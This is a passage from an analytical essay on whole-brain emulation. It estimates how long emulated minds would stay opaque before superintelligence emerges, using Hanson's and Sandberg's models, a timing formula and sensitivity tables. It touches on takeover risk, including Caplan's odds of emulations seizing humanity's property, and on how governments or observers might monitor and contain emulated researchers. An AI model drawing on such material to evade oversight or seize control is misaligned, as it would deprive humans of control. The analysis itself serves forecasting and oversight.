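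An online discussion, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, suggests that emulations would turn into neuromorphic AI even if they came first. Its author expects engineers to run billions of cheap experiments on emulated tissue, learn how structure relates to function, and change whatever limits performance. An employer who could get more work from an altered mind would soon stop using faithful copies. This comes close to denying the opacity argument's second and third premises, so it is not independent evidence against them. It also assumes that the experiments would be informative, but the study of the old microprocessor showed that a great many experiments can produce very little understanding. It is easier to accept the author's more modest point that the same people move between the two fields and take their findings with them.

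### Emulations in a world that already has capable AI

Most of the debate took place when emulations seemed likely to arrive before other forms of advanced AI, or at about the same time. As of late 2026, they would arrive in a world where AI systems already write software and do research, and those systems could help make the emulations. In the largest mapped sample of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, a whole brain of 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, so mapping one will require much better automation.

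AI would help less with the physical work. Technicians would still have to preserve, slice and stain the brain, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to test a cell model. Even with AI far better than today's, a first human emulation might take a year or more of laboratory work.

Once an emulation was running, AI systems could work on both the emulator and the mind. Improving the emulator would be easier than explaining the mind. In Anthropic's ranking test, Claude Opus 4.7 did only somewhat better than guessing, and a brain is harder to study than a language model. Better AI should still shorten the period of opacity, and could do so before emulated neuroscientists were available.

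AI systems could also make emulated workers unnecessary. The 20,000 or so chips that one emulation might occupy could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. An employer would choose the emulation only for work that required a particular person or a human mind. The researchers in Shulman's loop would then be AI systems from the start, improving their own software and hardware. The speed of the takeoff would depend on how hard designed AI is to improve, so emulations could remain opaque for decades without slowing it.

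The opacity of emulations would matter much more if governments halted the development of stronger AI but allowed emulation to continue. Some people favour this because emulations start with human values. Governments would then have to decide how much to let existing AI systems help decode emulated brains, since that help would make opacity less of an obstacle to self-improvement. They would also have to keep the emulations themselves from doing AI research, because even if human researchers obeyed the halt, it would not last long if a few thousand emulated researchers could carry on the same work in a data centre.

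## Working out how long the delay would last

Sandberg judged that emulated minds would improve slowly by the standards of their own society. Bostrom compared an emulation takeoff with one led by designed AI, and a government would compare either with the time it takes to pass a law. The same events can be slow by one of these standards and very fast by another, so an estimate of the delay needs a stated standard of comparison. The delay here runs from the first emulations that can do research at a reasonable price to the first machine intelligence far above human level, whether that is an improved emulation or a designed AI.

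### Calendar years, subjective years and doublings

Calendar time is the same for everyone. Subjective time depends on how fast an emulation runs. Economic time counts how many times world output has doubled, which roughly indicates how much money and hardware researchers have.

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience his era of a year or two as one or two thousand years. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 12 to 24 times during the era. Today's economy would take 180 to 360 years to double that many times.

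This economy would seem to grow slowly to the emulations. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a month as 83 years, while people today see the economy double every 15 years. In his 2012 talk, Hanson noted that even if the economy doubled every week, the fastest emulations might experience each doubling as a millennium or more. To do so, they would have to run at least 52,000 times as fast as humans.

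Hanson gets these figures partly by extrapolating from history. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he estimates that output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

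He estimates the length of the era in a similar way, from the rough pattern that each past era has had about the same total number of people, but three eras are very few to extrapolate from. An era of 20 doublings would last a little over a year if each doubling took three weeks, but more than four and a half years if each took twelve. "A year or two" is therefore best read as "probably less than a decade".

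### The clock that matters to humans

Humans have to respond in calendar time, however many centuries the emulations live through in the meantime. A law that takes two years to draft and pass would come into force after Hanson's era had ended.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib. Hanson had written that he could offer humans reasonable hope but few guarantees, and could say little about what might happen after the first year or two. Caplan calculated that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per human year would be around 40%. His figures imply about 100 generations per human year.

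Caplan's arithmetic also applies to discoveries. Suppose each generation of emulated scientists has a 0.5% chance of understanding the brain well enough to redesign it. With a hundred generations per calendar year, they would have a 40% chance of succeeding within one year and a 64% chance within two. Even if a hundred generations in a row failed, humans would gain only one extra year.

Humans could appoint emulated regulators, who would have centuries of subjective time to study each new development. But humans would need calendar time to choose these regulators and decide how far to trust them, so most of that work would have to happen beforehand. Hanson does expect some warning. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as predicting a transition of roughly a decade before the economy starts doubling every few months.

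### Turning research into calendar time

A forecaster can estimate the delay by going through the possible routes out of it: tweaks, self-study and designed AI. Each route involves some work that researchers must do in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the last, and some that copies can share. If *S* is the sequential work in subjective years, *P* is the shared work in subjective years, *N* is the number of copies and *v* is their speed relative to humans, the route takes roughly

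*T* = (*S* + *P*/*N*)/*v*

calendar years. This overstates the time if the two kinds of work can overlap, but by no more than a factor of two.

If a route needs 1,000 sequential years and very little else, it takes one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed and 100 years at 10 times, and extra copies make no difference. Suppose the route also needs a million years of work that copies can share. At 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 copies finish everything in two years, 10,000 in 1.1 years, and a million in a year and nine hours. The total can't fall below one year at that speed, however many copies there are.

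In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) applies the same reasoning to self-improving software. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

The formula also shows how to use a limited amount of hardware. If running an emulation twice as fast costs twice as much, as Hanson assumes, then the total hardware *H* is proportional to *N* times *v*, and the formula becomes

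*T* = *S*/*v* + *P*/*H*

Running a few fast copies instead of many slow ones reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. An owner in a hurry should therefore run fewer copies at the highest speed the machines allow.

The table applies the method to all three routes, assuming 100,000 copies.

| Route | Sequential years | Shared years | Time at 1,000 times human speed | Time at 10 times human speed |
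|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweaks | 10 | 4.8 million | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| Self-study | 1,000 | 10 million | 13 months | 110 years |
| Designed AI | 300 | 3 million | 4 months | 33 years |

The figures for tweaks come from the earlier example of 20 six-month rounds with 480,000 copies each. The figures for designed AI are based on Hanson's estimate of three more centuries and assume 10,000 researchers throughout. They also treat all 300 years as sequential, which is probably too pessimistic. The figures for self-study are guesses, set high on purpose to favour the opacity argument, since 10 million years of work would occupy 100,000 people for a century.

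Tweaks are the quickest route, but they would probably produce minds only somewhat better than the best humans, so they might not end the delay by themselves. They could still shorten the other routes by providing better researchers. Designed AI is the quickest route that could end the delay by itself, so on these figures the delay would last about four months at the higher speed and 33 years at the lower one.

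Having several routes shortens the expected delay even if each is uncertain. If three routes each had an independent 50% chance of success within a year, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight. But the routes are not independent, because slow hardware would hold back all of them.

### Which ingredient arrives last

The speed and number of the first emulations depend on which of Hanson's three ingredients (computers, scans or cell models) is ready last. If computers are last, the first emulation uses about as much computing power as anyone can afford. If scans or cell models are last, computers keep improving until they are ready, so more computing power is available than the first emulation needs (a hardware overhang).

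Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order is. He generated 100,000 scenarios with random values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience take. Computers came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used different historical data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and computers in 32%. Sandberg warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses, and the large change after switching price data supports his warning.

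Sandberg measures overhang as the number of emulations that a million dollars can run when the first one arrives. If computers are the last technology to be ready, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because he allowed budgets of up to a billion dollars. In the other cases it is often below 1,000, but it can reach billions if the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. He is unsure how seriously to take those extremes.

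**If computers are the last technology to be ready**, the delay would last decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that, at 20,000 AI chips per emulation, all the AI chips forecast to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, at no more than about five times human speed. If half the chips ran 1,000 emulated AI researchers, and the number of researchers doubled every two years as hardware improved, they would finish the 3 million years of work that can be shared in about 15 years. The 300 years of work that must be done in sequence would take them 60 years, or 24 if better machines let them run at 50 times human speed after the first 20. People would also have had years of warning, since Sandberg expects emulations of smaller animals to show that the method works before anyone can afford a human one.

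**Scanning comes last.** If the overhang is large enough to run 100,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed, the delay by the designed-AI route is about four months. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, Hanson expects scanning to improve fairly gradually, although a surprise investment could make a difference in such a small industry. The bigger problem is that the first person scanned might be copied billions of times before anyone scanned a second. Experimenters would then learn which tweaks suit that one brain but little about brains in general. This would slow self-study more than work on designed AI.

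**If cell models come last**, the overhang could be just as large, but with less warning. Hanson thinks progress in cell modelling is harder to predict and more likely to come in a sudden burst. Sandberg adds that a breakthrough might come after the field has seemed stuck for so long that hardly anyone is watching it. If laboratories had already stored scans of many people, they could start many different emulations within weeks. Researchers could then compare brains from the beginning, which should make self-study faster than if only one person had been scanned.

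Current evidence suggests that experimental data is a bigger obstacle than computers. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that it is the bottleneck, and point out that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the rules by which synapses change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty, because current high-resolution methods destroy the tissue and so can measure each synapse only once.

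A large overhang doesn't exist yet. All the AI chips of late 2026 could do the work of about 10,000 emulations at human speed, while the fast scenario needs the equivalent of 100 million. Closing that gap takes about 13 doublings of computing power, or 27 years at one doubling every two years. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every year, it would take 13 years. So if the missing data arrived in the 2030s, the first emulations might still be slow and expensive. A delay of only a few months becomes plausible if the data takes until the 2050s and computers keep improving until then.

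### The input that matters most

The next table starts from the four-month estimate for designed AI and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| Ten times as many copies | 3.6 months |
| A tenth as many copies | 7 months |
| A tenth of the sequential work | 3 weeks |
| Ten times the sequential work | 3 years |
| Ten times the speed | 12 days |
| A tenth of the speed | 3.3 years |
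| Two months of waiting for physical experiments | 6 months |

The emulations' speed matters most, because doubling it halves every part of the delay except physical waiting. The amount of sequential work matters almost as much. The number of copies matters much less once there are enough to share the work that can be done in parallel, though it would matter a great deal if there were only dozens of emulations at first.

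Estimates of emulations' top speed also differ widely. Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation would rise in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed, while current hardware may allow only about five times human speed. The largest existing simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but they are much simpler. In 2024 it ran at about 1/120 of real time on 14,000 graphics processors.

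Hanson is describing future machines built specially for emulation, so the limits of today's hardware do not show that he is wrong. But an expected delay of months depends on those machines, because the same 100,000 copies would need 66 years at five times human speed.

Nobody has measured how much research has to happen in sequence, either. The dates of past discoveries are a poor guide because a field can stall for lack of money or interest. A better test would be to give the same research problem to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI agents and see how quickly the gains from extra agents run out.

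### Whether research gets harder as it goes

The estimates so far treat the work as a fixed amount, but it may grow as researchers use up the easy ideas. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that the remaining problems are harder, so faster or cleverer researchers would face the same difficulty.

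He accepts that the first improvements to emulations might come quickly, for example from simplifying the neural model. But he objects that Bostrom gives no good reason to expect such gains to continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. The criticism is fair, and Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns after the early gains.

Diminishing returns lengthen the delay in subjective years, but may add little calendar time. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of ability takes one subjective year, and each later doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Ten doublings then take 1,023 subjective years, or just over one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed. If the number of researchers also doubled every month along with the economy, and they could share the work, the ten doublings would take a little over three months.

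Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how this can happen. Chips kept improving at the usual rate because companies increased their effort 18-fold, enough to offset the fall in productivity. That increase took 43 years, but it amounts to only a little over four doublings, which Hanson's economy would complete in about four months.

Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are a more serious problem for a forecast of months. New chip factories need materials, equipment and a lot of energy, and emulations cannot speed up the supply of these just by thinking faster. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. Linear gains were enough for chess programs to surpass every human player, but a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's might need far more hardware than one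 that is just better than any human's.

### Critics of the long subjective era

Hanson gives his era a thousand or more subjective years because he thinks designed AI is very hard. He informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human level. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander objects that Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, yet accepted a rough guess of a century for emulation without asking any neuroscientists. Alexander also points out that Hanson's evidence for weak returns to research funding came from a study of crops.

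Progress since 2016 has proved Alexander right about designed AI, but his correction matters less in calendar time if emulations run fast. At 1,000 times human speed, 50 sequential years of work take 18 days and 300 take less than four months, and most governments could do little in either period. At five times human speed, the same work takes 10 years and 60 years.

McCluskey also doubts the long era. He is least sure of the assumptions that emulations would live through many centuries before anyone built AI from scratch, and that their opacity would prevent major re-engineering for quite a while. He adds that someone might tweak an emulated bonobo until it was more intelligent than humans. A bonobo's brain is smaller than ours and should be easier to scan, so this could begin before human emulation was ready. The plan would require larger gains from tweaking than Hanson allows.

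In *Why Age of Em will happen*, Hanson argues that tasks and kinds of software vary so much that emulations might stay competitive for a long time, keeping many of their jobs even after designed software caught up with them. He may be right about the jobs, but the delay would end once any designed AI was far above human level, even if emulations still did most of the work in fields such as accounting.

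Hanson's guess about what would end the era of emulations is closer to the opacity argument. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he observes that new ways of calculating and communicating preceded each earlier era, as mathematics and writing preceded industry. He suggests that emulations might develop a better language for describing and manipulating brain states, which would let them share thoughts and use extra hardware to help them think. He calls the historical pattern only weak evidence. Such a language would make emulated minds much less opaque, so the era might end because emulations had become easier to understand.

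### Signs that the delay is ending

Economic statistics that come out every three months would cover 250 subjective years at a time if emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed. Human observers would need signs that they could check much more often, preferably through people with access to the data centres. The most useful would be these:

- **Speed.** An emulation works competently at 100 times human speed for a subjective year, which takes less than four days. A century of sequential research would then fit into one calendar year.
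- **Price.** A million dollars runs 1,000 emulations instead of one. This would show that an overhang exists, or that engineers have found large savings in the emulator.
- **Continuing gains from tweaks.** The tenth round of changes helps about as much as the first when experimenters retest it on fresh copies. If the gains have shrunk to almost nothing by then, tweaks alone are unlikely to end the delay.
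- **Redesign.** Someone merges two diverged copies, or moves a skill from one person's emulation to another's, and both old and new abilities survive.
- **A working language for brain states.** Emulations use ordinary software to carry out part of a thought and can take the result back into their own minds.
- **A change of researchers.** Laboratories stop assigning emulations to AI research because designed AI does it better. The designed-AI route would then be nearly complete, even if nobody had learned anything more about the brain.

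A sharp fall in the economy's doubling time would be a useful warning, but it would not show that minds were improving, since copying alone could cause it.
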